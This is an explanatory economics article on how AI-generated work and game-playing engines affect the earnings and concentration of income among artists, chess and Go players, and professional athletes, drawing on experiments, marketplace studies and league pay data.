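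Before they saw the AI's idea, amateur designers predicted that its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. They changed their minds as soon as they read the idea, before playing the game. Conlon and Schwardmann worry that people who don't see replacement coming have no reason to retrain or change occupation early, so losing their work will hurt them more.

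Most participants also liked the job. About 81% of the amateurs' answers showed at least moderate pride in their game, and about 87% showed at least moderate enjoyment of designing it. On average, designers would have paid 41 cents to design and sell a game rather than skip the task. Watching the AI lowered their pride by 0.14 standard deviations, even though their own games improved afterwards, and had no statistically detectable effect on their enjoyment. National income does not include pride, so an economy in which AI designed all the games would look richer even if designers lost that pride.

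Conlon and Schwardmann are cautious about applying their results to performers. They expect them to hold for creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. Their participants designed games in minutes instead of weeks and paid in cents. Customers also never got to know a designer, and Conlon and Schwardmann think familiarity might bring out a preference for humans that a label doesn't.

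### A tune or a final

The computer games were outputs, meaning things a buyer can use without caring who made them. A catchy tune or a picture on a website can also be an output. In other cases, people pay for an event or a person. Someone who buys a ticket to a cup final wants to be there when particular people compete, and a film of an equally exciting match that never took place would be a different product.

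Conlon and Schwardmann's results apply most directly to outputs, such as background music for adverts or artwork for a phone game. They suggest that the people who make these can't count on customers paying extra because a human did the work. Goldberg and Lam's study of an online image marketplace similarly found that AI-generated images are substitutes for human-made ones, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

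Sales on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models that architects and game designers use as components, seem to count against this. Fortune (2026) reports that one in six models uploaded to the site was AI-generated, but that these models made up only 2.6% of sales and brought in $1 of every $90 in revenue. They therefore earned less than half the average revenue per sale. Real purchases are valuable evidence, but these don't show whether buyers preferred human work as such. Buyers may have found the AI models harder to use, and new uploads also compete with a catalogue of more than two million models.

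AI may do little harm to people whose work is bought because of who made it. Christie's auction of AI art in early 2025 raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). The highest price, $277,200, was for a work by Refik Anadol, who had already shown work at events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos. Buyers were willing to pay a great deal for pictures made with AI's help, as long as they came from a well-known artist.

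Listeners can form a similar attachment to a band. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes hearing an album by Geese and almost immediately researching the musicians. The more he learned about them, the more the songs meant to him. He accepts that an advanced AI might one day produce the same album, but doubts that it could replace the artists. This is weak evidence because it comes from one listener, and Abel and Johnson's readers give some reason for doubt. They had read about a real, acclaimed author and still paid no more for a story they believed was his. However, most of them had probably never heard of him before, so they were unlikely to be fans already.

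For live events, Imas and Madarász's results are the most relevant. A stadium has a fixed number of seats, and many of the people who can't get one want it badly. Their participants paid more in that situation. A machine also can't offer the people left outside an equally good final, because the final is a contest between people. But none of these experiments involved selling tickets, so the case for a human premium at live events rests mainly on the achievement argument and on what spectators already do.

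Recordings fall between the two. A fan who follows a singer's life and someone who wants quiet music to study to may play the same track. The person studying might not notice if the streaming service replaced it with an AI-generated one.

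## How does competition from AI change who earns what?

When a streaming service swaps a student's background music for an AI-generated track, a human musician loses a fraction of a cent. If those losses fall mainly on little-known musicians, the top earners take a larger share of what human musicians make. Their share stays the same if all musicians lose the same proportion of their income, though everyone earns less.

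The five singers from the earlier example can show the difference. With the exponent s at 10, their incomes ranged from about $444,000 down to $48,000. Suppose a singer needs $50,000 a year to stay in music full-time, so four of them can. (The $60,000 outside wage from before gives the same counts in the table below.)

### The same five singers with AI in the market

Suppose AI music takes half of all spending and every singer's income halves. Losses are spread roughly evenly like this when AI tracks draw on the same pool of streaming royalties as human tracks. The best singer still earns 44% of what human singers earn in total, but she earns $222,000 less than before. The fourth singer now earns $44,000 and has to find another job.

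AI might instead replace mainly the lower-ranked singers, whose listeners are less attached to them. Suppose the best singer loses no income to AI, while the second to fifth lose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of theirs. The best singer's share of the income earned by human singers rises to 56%, although she earns no more than before.

AI can also help stars reach more people, as television once did. Dubbing lets audiences understand a performer in other languages, a digital replica can perform while she rests, and software can make a version of a song for each listener. This makes it easier for audiences everywhere to choose the same performer, which raises s. If s rises to 20 and listeners still spend $1 million on human singers, the best singer's share rises to about 65% and the worst singer's falls below 1%.

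| Quality | Before AI | AI takes half from everyone | AI takes most from the lowest ranks | AI widens stars' reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $444,000 (44%) | $222,000 (44%) | $444,000 (56%) | $653,000 (65%) |
| 95 | $266,000 (27%) | $133,000 (27%) | $213,000 (27%) | $234,000 (23%) |
| 90 | $155,000 (15%) | $77,000 (15%) | $93,000 (12%) | $79,000 (8%) |
| 85 | $87,000 (9%) | $44,000 (9%) | $35,000 (4%) | $25,000 (3%) |
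| 80 | $48,000 (5%) | $24,000 (5%) | $10,000 (1%) | $8,000 (0.8%) |
| All five | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $794,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Singers above $50,000 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Three singers can still make a living however AI enters the market, but the best singer's income halves, stays the same or rises by almost half, depending on how it enters. The best singer's income would therefore show which change had happened, while the number of surviving professionals would not.

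### When AI concentrates income

A short formula gives the condition:

best singer's new share = her old share × (fraction of her income she keeps ÷ fraction of their total income that all the singers keep)

If AI takes half of everyone's income, she and the group each keep 0.5 of theirs, so her share stays at 44% of a smaller total. If it takes most from the lowest ranks, she keeps everything and the group keeps 0.794 of its income, so her share rises to 44% ÷ 0.794, or 56%. AI therefore concentrates income among humans only if the top earners lose a smaller percentage than human performers as a whole, or gain while the others don't.

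A singer can get a larger share of spending and still earn less. Suppose AI widens the best singer's reach but also takes the same proportion of income from all five singers. She gets 65% of the remaining spending, but she earns less than her original $444,000 once AI takes more than about 32% of the total.

Income can also become more concentrated when all performers lose the same share of it, because some of them quit. If singers who earn less than $50,000 leave and their listeners move to the others, four singers share the money before AI, and the best gets 47% of it. After AI takes half of all spending, only three singers are left, and the best gets 51% of what remains.

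If AI is simply one more competitor, the formula for the singers' shares predicts that every human singer loses the same percentage of income, because the ratio between two singers' incomes depends only on their own qualities. An AI singer of quality 108 would take about half the money. The formula predicts the same loss from 21 AI singers of quality 80, each no better than the worst human, which is hard to believe. It treats every extra singer as something new to like, but real listeners who ignore the worst human singer would probably ignore 21 more like her. If mediocre AI music replaces any human music, it will probably be the music it most resembles, and then the lowest-ranked singers would lose most.

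### Have artists' earnings fallen?

So far, there is little sign that AI has reduced the average earnings of American artists. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026) compared artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024 using an index of how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Makridis's Gallup article, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. If language models were cutting artists' pay, earnings in the high-scoring occupations should have fallen behind after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

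In payroll data, the estimated effect of AI exposure on earnings is slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. In census survey data, which also cover the self-employed, artists in the more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, and the gain faded somewhat in 2024. But some versions of the analysis show weaker employment growth in the exposed occupations in 2023.

Working hours changed more clearly, rising in the exposed occupations from 2022 and staying higher through 2024. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be producing more drafts and experimenting more without earning more for it. People who work longer for about the same annual income earn less per hour, which annual earnings figures don't show.

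These averages can't show who gained and who lost within an occupation. If star composers earned more and ordinary ones less, the average could stay level. Artists who quit also drop out of the data, which could make the remaining ones look better off. The index measures exposure to language models, so it may miss much of the threat from image and music generators. Makridis warns in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that the data cover only the early days of the technology.

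### Whose work has AI replaced?

Stock images, which companies license for adverts and articles, are the clearest case of weaker artists leaving. In December 2022, one of the largest platforms began accepting AI-generated images, except in markets where brand names made them a legal risk. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared the markets that allowed AI images with those that didn't. Where they were allowed, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, but the number selling images made without AI fell by about 23%. Total sales grew by 39%, while sales of non-AI images fell substantially.

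The artists who kept working without AI produced better images on average, according to a model that predicts how well an image will sell. Goldberg and Lam take this as a sign that low-quality artists were the ones leaving, which would fit the example where the lowest ranks lose the most to AI. But they tracked sellers and sales, not each artist's annual earnings, and a stock photographer who sells nothing on one platform may sell elsewhere.

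Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime- and manga-style art, reacted almost the opposite way. Artists post work there to attract an audience, then sell that audience subscriptions, commissions and books. In October 2022 Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI was making about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. Characters in a comic have to look the same in every panel, and the generator could draw a character differently each time, even from the same instructions.

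*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to measure the effect on people who were already posting. It follows about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists until March 2023. The two groups' posting had moved together before the launch, so the comic artists give a rough idea of what illustrators would have done without the generator. Illustrators' posting fell by about 10.1% relative to that of the comic artists. Fewer than 0.5% of the established artists had switched to making mostly AI images.

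Posting fell more among illustrators with more at stake. Those who mostly linked their posts to sites selling their work posted 14.3% less, compared with 9.4% less for the rest. The most prolific 1%, who had posted more than about 12 works a month, posted around 15% less. Most of the others in the top half posted 7% to 10% less, while the bottom half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

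Attention fell more than output did. Users bookmark pictures they like, and the average illustration's monthly bookmarks fell by about 30% relative to comics. The drop was larger for franchises that attracted more AI images. Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with AI. The 15% whose usual subjects were most exposed to AI images began to draw from a wider range of franchises, and the 15% who relied most on tags popular with AI users used those tags less.

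Kim and colleagues provide good evidence that AI images took attention from human artists, but not that AI images hurt the best-paid artists most. They ranked artists by how often they posted, and someone who posts one careful painting a month may earn more than someone who posts 12 sketches. Bookmarks don't measure income either. If some viewers moved from illustrations to comics, comparing the two would also exaggerate the loss.

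Studies of freelance marketplaces come closer to showing how AI affects income by rank. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI fared no better than others and may have fared worst. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study in which image generators reduced work and earnings even for high-quality freelancers in artistic jobs. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the effect on high-quality workers isn't always statistically significant, and describes research on translation in which earnings fell most in high-volume or lower-quality work.

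A high rating on a freelance site may protect people less than fame does, because clients usually want a good logo and don't mind who drew it.

Books have had many more AI works, with little displacement so far. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, according to Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. They ran detection software on previews of about 48,000 books and used the number of reader ratings to measure how widely people read each one. The AI books received, on average, about 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and age.

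Reimers and Waldfogel also found that, in categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-read new books in a month were no more widely read than before, while lower-ranked new books were read more widely. AI helped add modestly successful books but not bestsellers. Authors who were already active published more than before, and their output of books without AI held steady.

That suggests AI has posed little threat to established bestselling authors, while authors who sell a few hundred copies face many more rivals. But ratings are only a proxy for sales, and the gap between AI and human books narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025. If the gap closes, AI books may reach the top 200.

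### A wider audience for stars

YouTube's figures on dubbing are some evidence that AI widens stars' reach. *Unlock a world of viewers with multi-language audio* reports that creators who added soundtracks in other languages got, on average, over 25% of their watch time from viewers outside the video's main language. Views of the chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled. The science presenter Mark Rober dubs each video into more than 30 languages on average. YouTube has an interest in promoting the feature, and creators who dub probably already had foreign viewers.

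Dubbing is also open to people who aren't famous. YouTube (2026) says that millions of channels use its automatic version, which works in 27 languages. Stars may still benefit most. Language used to protect a cook making videos in Vietnamese from competition with Jamie Oliver. Once both dub their videos, she can reach viewers in Britain, but he can also reach her audience, and he is better known.

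A growing share of what advertisers pay online creators goes to the highest earners. CreatorIQ's *Top 10% of Creators Earned 62% of Payments in 2025* (2026) analyses what brands paid creators through the marketing company's software. The top 10% received 62% of that money in 2025. Their share was 53% in 2023, and the top 1%'s share rose from 15% to 21% over the same two years, according to Business Insider's *Creator income inequality is rising as top influencers rake in big paydays*.

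Total payments more than doubled in that time, so the other 90% of creators together received at least 60% more money than before, though more people may have shared it. Still, 67% of 5,095 creators surveyed made less than $10,000 a year from their content, according to TheWrap's *A 67% Majority of Creators Earn Less Than $10,000 per Year* (2026).

None of these payment figures separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as advertisers deciding that famous faces are a safer choice. As the economist Paul Ormerod argues in *The economics of superstars*, the creative industries were very unequal long before AI or the internet, so rising concentration alone doesn't show that AI is responsible.

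### What could spread the money out

AI might narrow the income gap between stars and everyone else by making it cheaper for unknown artists to produce professional work. If AI tools raise the four weaker singers to qualities of 98, 96, 94 and 92 and s stays at 10, the best singer's income falls from $444,000 to $289,000, and the fifth singer's rises from $48,000 to $126,000.

Such incomes would attract newcomers. If 12 more singers of quality 92 joined, each would earn about $50,000 and the best singer about $115,000. The $1 million that supported four singers would then support 17. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, model the same opposing effects on pay across occupations. AI makes workers more productive, which tends to raise their pay, but it also reduces the expertise a job requires, so more people can compete for it.

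A simulation offers some evidence that AI tools can narrow income gaps between creators. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), researchers gave simulated video creators an AI planning assistant. Their average income from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6%, and inequality in that income, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell from 0.624 to 0.584. Inequality kept falling as more of the creators used the assistant. Whether this would hold for real creators depends on how well the simulation imitates them.

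If Adler is right that audiences follow whoever is already popular, stars could keep their lead even after everyone else had caught up in skill, so levelling quality would have much less effect.

AI could also help people find art that suits unusual tastes, which might give small artists an audience. The stock-image market gives reason to doubt this. AI increased production and sales most in small, specialised markets, giving buyers with unusual needs more choice, but Goldberg and Lam found that almost all production in those markets shifted to AI.

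Automation could replace stars too. Digitopoly's *Can Digital Technologies Replace Superstars?* gives the example of Aimi Eguchi, a digital pop star in Japan in 2011. AI acts now earn money for the people who upload them. A blues act called Enlly Blue made its uploader about $380,000 on Spotify, according to Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026). The $6.1 million is an estimate by Kapwing, which sells AI editing software, and about $2 million of it comes from a YouTube channel whose creator says she remixes music with traditional equipment.

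If an AI character took half of the best singer's income and nothing from the others, the second-best singer would become the highest-paid human, with 34% of what humans earn. The human singers' incomes would be more equal than before, but only because $222,000 had gone to the character's owner. A company that owned AI rivals to all five singers and took half of each one's income would collect $500,000, more than the best singer earned before AI. That money would be a return on software instead of pay for performing, so the labour share would fall even if the remaining income were divided more equally.

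## What happened to chess and Go after machines became the best players?

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since the late 1990s, far longer than singers or illustrators have. Chess is therefore the closest thing we have to a long-run test of what happens to a human contest once software wins it. The test is rough because we can't compare the result with a world where nobody built a strong chess program.

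### From Deep Blue to engines nobody can beat

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. At the first such event, in León, Spain, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a few weeks earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and programs. They finished ahead of some teams that included grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

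For a few years, chess played by people directing engines looked like a model for office work. But overruling an engine helps only when the person is right and the engine is wrong. That became rare as engines improved, and by the mid-2010s a human partner was more likely to make a move worse than better. People still play correspondence chess, in which they have days to think and may use engines, but nearly all games between the top players end in draws.

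The Elo rating system gives an idea of the gap today. It turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, has a rating of 2804 from FIDE, the international chess federation (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against one another, rated the free engine Stockfish at 3792 in May 2026. The 988-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.34%, or about one point from 300 games. This is only a rough estimate, because the engines are rated against other engines, so their scale may not match the human one.

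### More players, and a large audience for people

Chess.com, the largest chess website, grew from 100 million members in December 2022 to 250 million a little over three years later, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Those members are accounts, many of them dormant. The company's quarterly *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million users a day in early 2026, about 4% of the membership but 18% more than a year earlier. Most of them seem to want human opponents, even though the site offers bots at every level. People played 23 million games against each other there on 17 February 2026, according to *State of Chess* (2026), which excludes games against bots from that count.

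Chess also kept its spectators. The world championship's peak audience rose from 260,000 simultaneous viewers in 2018 to 613,000 in 2021, when people watched 12.6 million hours in total, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). For the 2024 match, afaqs' *Can Gukesh's victory be a game changer for chess sponsorships?* reports a peak of 200,000 on a single Indian webcast, which is a poor guide to the worldwide total.

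Engines have their own championship, the TCEC, and Stockfish won its latest season in April 2026 with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses against an engine called Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026). Chessdom reports that the organisers claim at least a million viewers a season, but that figure adds up visits over several months and may count the same person many times. By comparison, 613,000 people watched one game of the 2021 match at once. A famous commentator apparently helps attract viewers even to a contest between machines. When Kaggle, a data science platform, staged a chess contest between language models in August 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, provided daily commentary on his own stream, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025).

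Engines also made human games easier to follow. Amateurs can't judge a grandmaster's position themselves, but an engine shows them at once who is winning and when somebody has blundered. The official broadcast of the 2026 title match in Geneva added AI estimates of each player's winning chances and a tool that predicts the next move, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026).

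The same engines make cheating easy, since a few good moves at the right moments can decide a game between strong players. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St Louis after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than Niemann had admitted. Prospect's *How content creation took over chess* (2024) recounts what followed. Niemann admitted cheating online at 12 and at 16 but denied cheating in tournament games. In a 72-page report, Chess.com found no concrete statistical evidence of cheating in the game with Carlsen but judged that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Niemann sued for $100 million, a judge dismissed the case, and the parties settled in 2023.

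Cheating scandals threaten the contest between unaided people that spectators come to see, but they also draw crowds. According to ChessTech's *Most watched top game* (2021), 1.25 million people watched Irene Sukandar, an Indonesian professional, play an amateur whom others had accused of cheating online. That is about twice the peak audience for that year's title match. Some of the growth in viewing therefore came from drama rather than an appetite for the best human chess.

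### What the prize lists show

Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen tops chess earnings in 2025* (2026) lists the 20 players who won the most prize money that year.

| Rank in 2025 | Player | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magnus Carlsen | $1,455,276 |
| 2 | Fabiano Caruana | $889,598 |
| 5 | Alireza Firouzja | $455,047 |
| 10 | Javokhir Sindarov | $349,955 |
| 20 | Anna Muzychuk | $166,143 |

Carlsen won almost nine times as much as the player in 20th place. Only 26 players in the world won more than $100,000, although that was a sharp rise on earlier years. Earnings fall quickly below that level. Shakhriyar Mamedyarov and Teimour Radjabov have each won more than $1 million over their careers, but in 2025 they won $38,639 and $6,275, according to Idman.Biz's *Chess.com ranks top prize money earners in chess history* (2026). That count excludes events with prize funds of $10,000 or less. Lists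 also differ on the top players' earnings, and Logos Press' *Top 10 Highest-Paid Chess Players in 2025* (2026) credits Caruana with $1 million.

A single event can provide most of a player's winnings for the year. Ju Wenjun, the women's world champion, won $300,000 of her $342,203 at one event. Gukesh Dommaraju, who held the open world title but had no title match in 2025, came 17th in winnings with $202,292.

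The top players' 2026 winnings were closer together until late November. By 19 November, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu had won $666,229, Caruana $664,326, Sindarov $589,061 and Carlsen $555,959, according to the company World Chess. It counts events differently, so its totals don't compare directly with the 2025 list. The world championship began five days later with a prize fund of $2.5 million, so either finalist could earn more from the match than anyone had won that year until then.

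Much of this money comes from patrons. The billionaire Rex Sinquefield and his Saint Louis Chess Club back the Grand Chess Tour, a circuit of invitational events that offered $2 million in 2026. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund finances the Esports World Cup, which put up $1.5 million for a single chess tournament, according to Front Office Sports' *The Planet's Best Chess Players Are Having Their LIV Golf Moment* (2026). The two events clashed in August, and some players, who have no union to negotiate for them, had signed contracts to appear at both. These prize funds are weak evidence of what the public would pay to watch people play, because patrons can set them at any level or withdraw them.

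Nikita Vitiugov, who played just below the level of the invitational circuit, effectively quit professional chess in 2026, when he was England's highest-rated player and in the world's top 100. World Chess' *Below 2700, Chess Doesn't Pay* quotes him as telling the Russian site Sports.ru that playing below a rating of 2700 "is not profitable", particularly for someone living in London. He also quit because, at 39, he no longer expected to improve and disliked a circuit that rewards playing many games over preparing deeply for a few.

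Vitiugov's rating was 2666. By the Elo formula, he should score about 45% against a player rated exactly 2700 and 31% against Carlsen at his December rating. This is an example of Rosen's pattern, in which small differences in skill go with very large differences in pay. The 2700 cutoff also excludes most elite players. The top 100 had an average rating of 2683 in June 2026, according to chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players*, which counted 297,286 active rated players.

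### Streaming and lessons

Chess players outside the top few dozen mostly earn their living from chess-related work such as coaching. "Most chess players live quite modestly," says Sergey Karjakin, who lost the 2016 title match to Carlsen, in Life.ru's *Миллионы — только для избранных* (2026). He says many realise they won't reach the elite and turn to coaching. The best players often charge over $100 an hour for lessons, according to Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year*.

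Teaching spreads money among many coaches, much as weddings do among bands, but software can teach too. Chess.com says a million people already use the new automated coaches in its app, and new users in India will soon get one with the persona of Viswanathan Anand, the former world champion. Local teachers who used to compete with each other will then face an automated coach modelled on the country's most famous player.

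Streaming can pay better than tournaments, but it is at least as top-heavy. Nakamura's channel drew 7.9 million hours of viewing in a year, about 6 million more than the next chess streamer's, according to Stream Hatchet's *Chess streaming proves its staying power with the Candidates Tournament 2024* (2024). Streaming also rewards somewhat different skills. Levy Rozman, of the channel GothamChess, was the first chess YouTuber to pass five million subscribers, and he isn't a grandmaster. Qiyu Zhou, a former world youth champion who had trained at least six hours a day until she was 18, gave up competition to stream. Adler's theory, in which audiences gather around performers who are already familiar, fits this market better than Rosen's.

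Online tournaments add little to chess players' income. Chess.com raised the prize fund of Titled Tuesday, its weekly event for titled players, to $10,000, nearly three times the old total, according to *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*. That is $520,000 a year, enough to pay about ten people $50,000 each if nobody else won anything.

### Go after AlphaGo

Computers took much longer to beat the best players at Go, a board game with professional circuits in Korea, Japan and China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. A year later it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

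Lee Sedol retired in November 2019 at 36, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Go evidently lost its meaning for him once machines played it better, and people often cite his retirement as proof that this happens in any contest. But most of his colleagues kept playing, and Lee was also past his peak and had been in dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, over its cut of players' winnings.

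The best players could still earn well after machines overtook them. Shin Jin-seo, who succeeded Lee Sedol as Korea's top Go player, earned about 1.44 billion won (roughly $1.1 million) in prize money in 2022, breaking the record Lee had set in 2014, two years before he lost to AlphaGo. In Japan, though, the Mainichi newspaper, which sponsors the country's oldest title, the Honinbo, cut the first prize from 28 million yen to 8.5 million starting with the 2024 tournament and shortened the final from seven games to five. AI is unlikely to be the cause, because newspapers have long paid for Japan's main titles, and both their readership and the number of Go players had been shrinking for decades before AlphaGo.

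In China, companies sponsor clubs in a national league, and these clubs also used to hire leading Korean players. The Chinese Go Association barred foreign players from its leagues in 2025, after a dispute over a penalty against Ke Jie in the final of Korea's LG Cup. Korean professionals lost a source of income for reasons unrelated to software.

AI changed training far more than it changed pay. Professionals used to study in groups and learn from stronger colleagues. Now anyone with a good computer can use a free Go program such as KataGo to evaluate every move of a game. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of their decisions improved markedly after AI overtook them. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and the quality of those moves improved.

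Go has also had cheating cases. In 2020, Korea's Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year after she used AI in an online game.

### How far these games are a guide

Few people made a living from chess even before engines became strong, so engines aren't the reason the profession is small. In earlier times, only world champions managed to make ends meet from chess, according to ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026). Title matches were already lucrative by 1990, when Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million. The 2024 match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, according to Rahal's *FIDE World Championship Game 14*, which is worth about a third as much after inflation. Prize money has since spread to a few dozen players, so the profession grew slightly while machines were the best players. The pandemic, streaming and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*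 probably contributed more to that growth than engines did.

The objection therefore rules out the conclusion that machine superiority narrowed the profession. Audiences still preferred human players, partly because they admire human achievement, but that preference supported very few livelihoods. The concentration of winnings among top players is only part of the reason. The top 20 players of 2025 won $8.5 million in total, which would have supported only 170 people at $50,000 each. Chess.com takes in over $100 million a year, according to Sherwood News, but that was less than a dollar per member when it had 150 million members. People can enjoy playing one another without paying a professional.

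Chess grew while most of its followers had ordinary jobs, and it is unclear whether it would do as well if those jobs disappeared. Fans' subscriptions and donations to streamers come largely out of their wages. If fans lost those wages, chess would depend more on patrons, or on whatever income governments provided. But people without jobs would have more time to play and watch.

Vitiugov's 2700 line depends partly on what a clever person can earn in London outside chess. If those wages collapsed, a player like him might stay in chess for much less money, and the number of professionals could rise while their incomes fell. At $10,000 each, the top 20's prize money would support 850 people, still only about 0.3% of the world's active rated players.

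## How many people can live from professional sport?

Chess prize money supports a few dozen people. Sports with large television audiences support more, and roster rules make it easy to count the places in North America's four big men's leagues.

| League | Clubs | Roster | Places | Lowest full-season pay, 2025 or 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL (American football) | 32 | 53 | 1,696 | $840,000 |
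| MLB (baseball) | 30 | 26 | 780 | $760,000 |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 32 | 23 | 736 | $775,000 |
| NBA (basketball) | 30 | 15 | 450 | $1.27 million |
| All four | 124 | | 3,662 | |

The total of 3,662 leaves out the reserves and injured players whom clubs also pay, so more people than that earn a wage from these leagues in a season. It also includes about 200 places at Canadian clubs.

Most American athletes work outside these leagues. About 19,100 people worked as athletes in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Athletes and Sports Competitors*, and about a fifth of them were self-employed. That is roughly one American worker in 8,700. Athletes' median pay was $62,360, about a quarter more than the median for all occupations, and the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $24,960. The bureau expects only 1,000 more jobs by 2034.

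Most of these athletes earn far less than the average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a mean of $328,830 and a median of $70,280 for the 14,930 employed athletes it counts, three-quarters of whom earned $201,140 or less. The four leagues' places equal about a quarter of that count, and each paid at least $700,000 for a full season. A player who just misses the top league can therefore earn far less than one who just makes it. In 2023, the lowest-paid player in major league baseball earned $720,000, while a player one level down, in Triple-A, could earn as little as $35,800.

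Far more young people play sport than reach the professional leagues. American high schools have about 1.03 million football players, according to *Estimated Probability of Competing in College Athletics* (2026) by the NCAA, which runs most American college sport. If a quarter of them leave school each year, that is about 257,000 people. The NFL drafted 257 players in 2025, or about one for every thousand leavers. Being drafted doesn't guarantee a career either. Only five of the 224 players NHL clubs drafted in 2025 had played in an NHL game by March 2026.

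Many more college basketball players turn professional in lower leagues than through the NBA draft. About 4,359 men left college basketball in 2024, and the NBA drafted 43 of them (1%). Another 906 found professional work within a year, mostly abroad or in the NBA's development league, so about 22% of leavers played for pay somewhere. Male college athletes expect much better odds. In an NCAA survey covering all sports, 57% of men and 24% of women thought they were at least somewhat likely to become professionals or Olympians, according to Deseret News (2026).

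### Why more money adds few places

The NFL introduced a limit on each club's total wages in 1994, at $34.6 million. By 2025 the limit was $279.2 million, eight times as much, while consumer prices had a little more than doubled. The league grew from 28 clubs to 32 over that time, which added only 14% more places for players, so nearly all the extra money went into higher pay per player.

The US Open tennis tournament also raised pay without adding places in its singles draws, which stayed at 128 players each. Its total player compensation rose 44%, from $75 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2026, according to Field Level Media's *U.S. Open has record prize money but pushes back on revenue-share model* (2026).

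League owners have good reasons not to add clubs. The NFL divides its national television income equally among its clubs, and the Green Bay Packers, who publish their accounts, received $432.6 million from the league in the year to March 2025. If a 33rd club brought in no extra national income, each existing club would lose about $13 million a year. The new club would have to pay a large entry fee to make up for that, and it would need 53 players who weren't good enough for the other clubs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says expansion is rare because new teams are costly and risky. The NFL last added a club in 2002, the NBA in 2004 and MLB in 1998.

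A rival league could hire the players that the top league leaves out, but fans mostly want to watch the best. The rival can copy everything about the top league except its rank, which is a positional good in Hirsch's sense. In American football, the Alliance of American Football collapsed during its first season in 2019, and the XFL went bankrupt in 2020. A later spring league, the UFL, began in 2024 with eight teams.

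In 2025 the NFL's salary cap came to about $8.9 billion across all clubs, enough to pay 89,000 people $100,000 each. The league employs about 1,700 players, plus reserves, because the number of places depends on how many players a club may register and how many clubs the owners admit. Growing demand for sport can therefore make players much richer without giving many more people a living.

A sport can lose professional places even as it grows richer. Before the 2021 season, MLB cut the number of minor-league clubs affiliated with its teams from about 160 to 120.

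### Where places are growing

Women's leagues have added places fastest. The WNBA grew from 12 clubs in 2024 to 15 in 2026, and the National Women's Soccer League grew from 14 to 16. The Professional Women's Hockey League began in 2024 with six teams and had eight in the 2025–26 season. At normal roster sizes, these seven new teams created about 130 places, which is a lot for leagues of this size but less than the number of players at three NFL clubs. A six-team volleyball league, League One Volleyball, also started in 2025. About 493,000 girls play volleyball in American high schools, so a few new teams change little for most of them.

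College sport may be the largest new source of pay. A legal settlement now allows colleges in the top division to share revenue directly with athletes, as the Economic Policy Institute's *A snapshot of college athletes* describes. The limit was about $20.5 million per college in the first year. Most of the country's roughly 557,000 college athletes will receive little of this money because colleges give the largest share to football and men's basketball. Athletes can also compete in college for only a short time.

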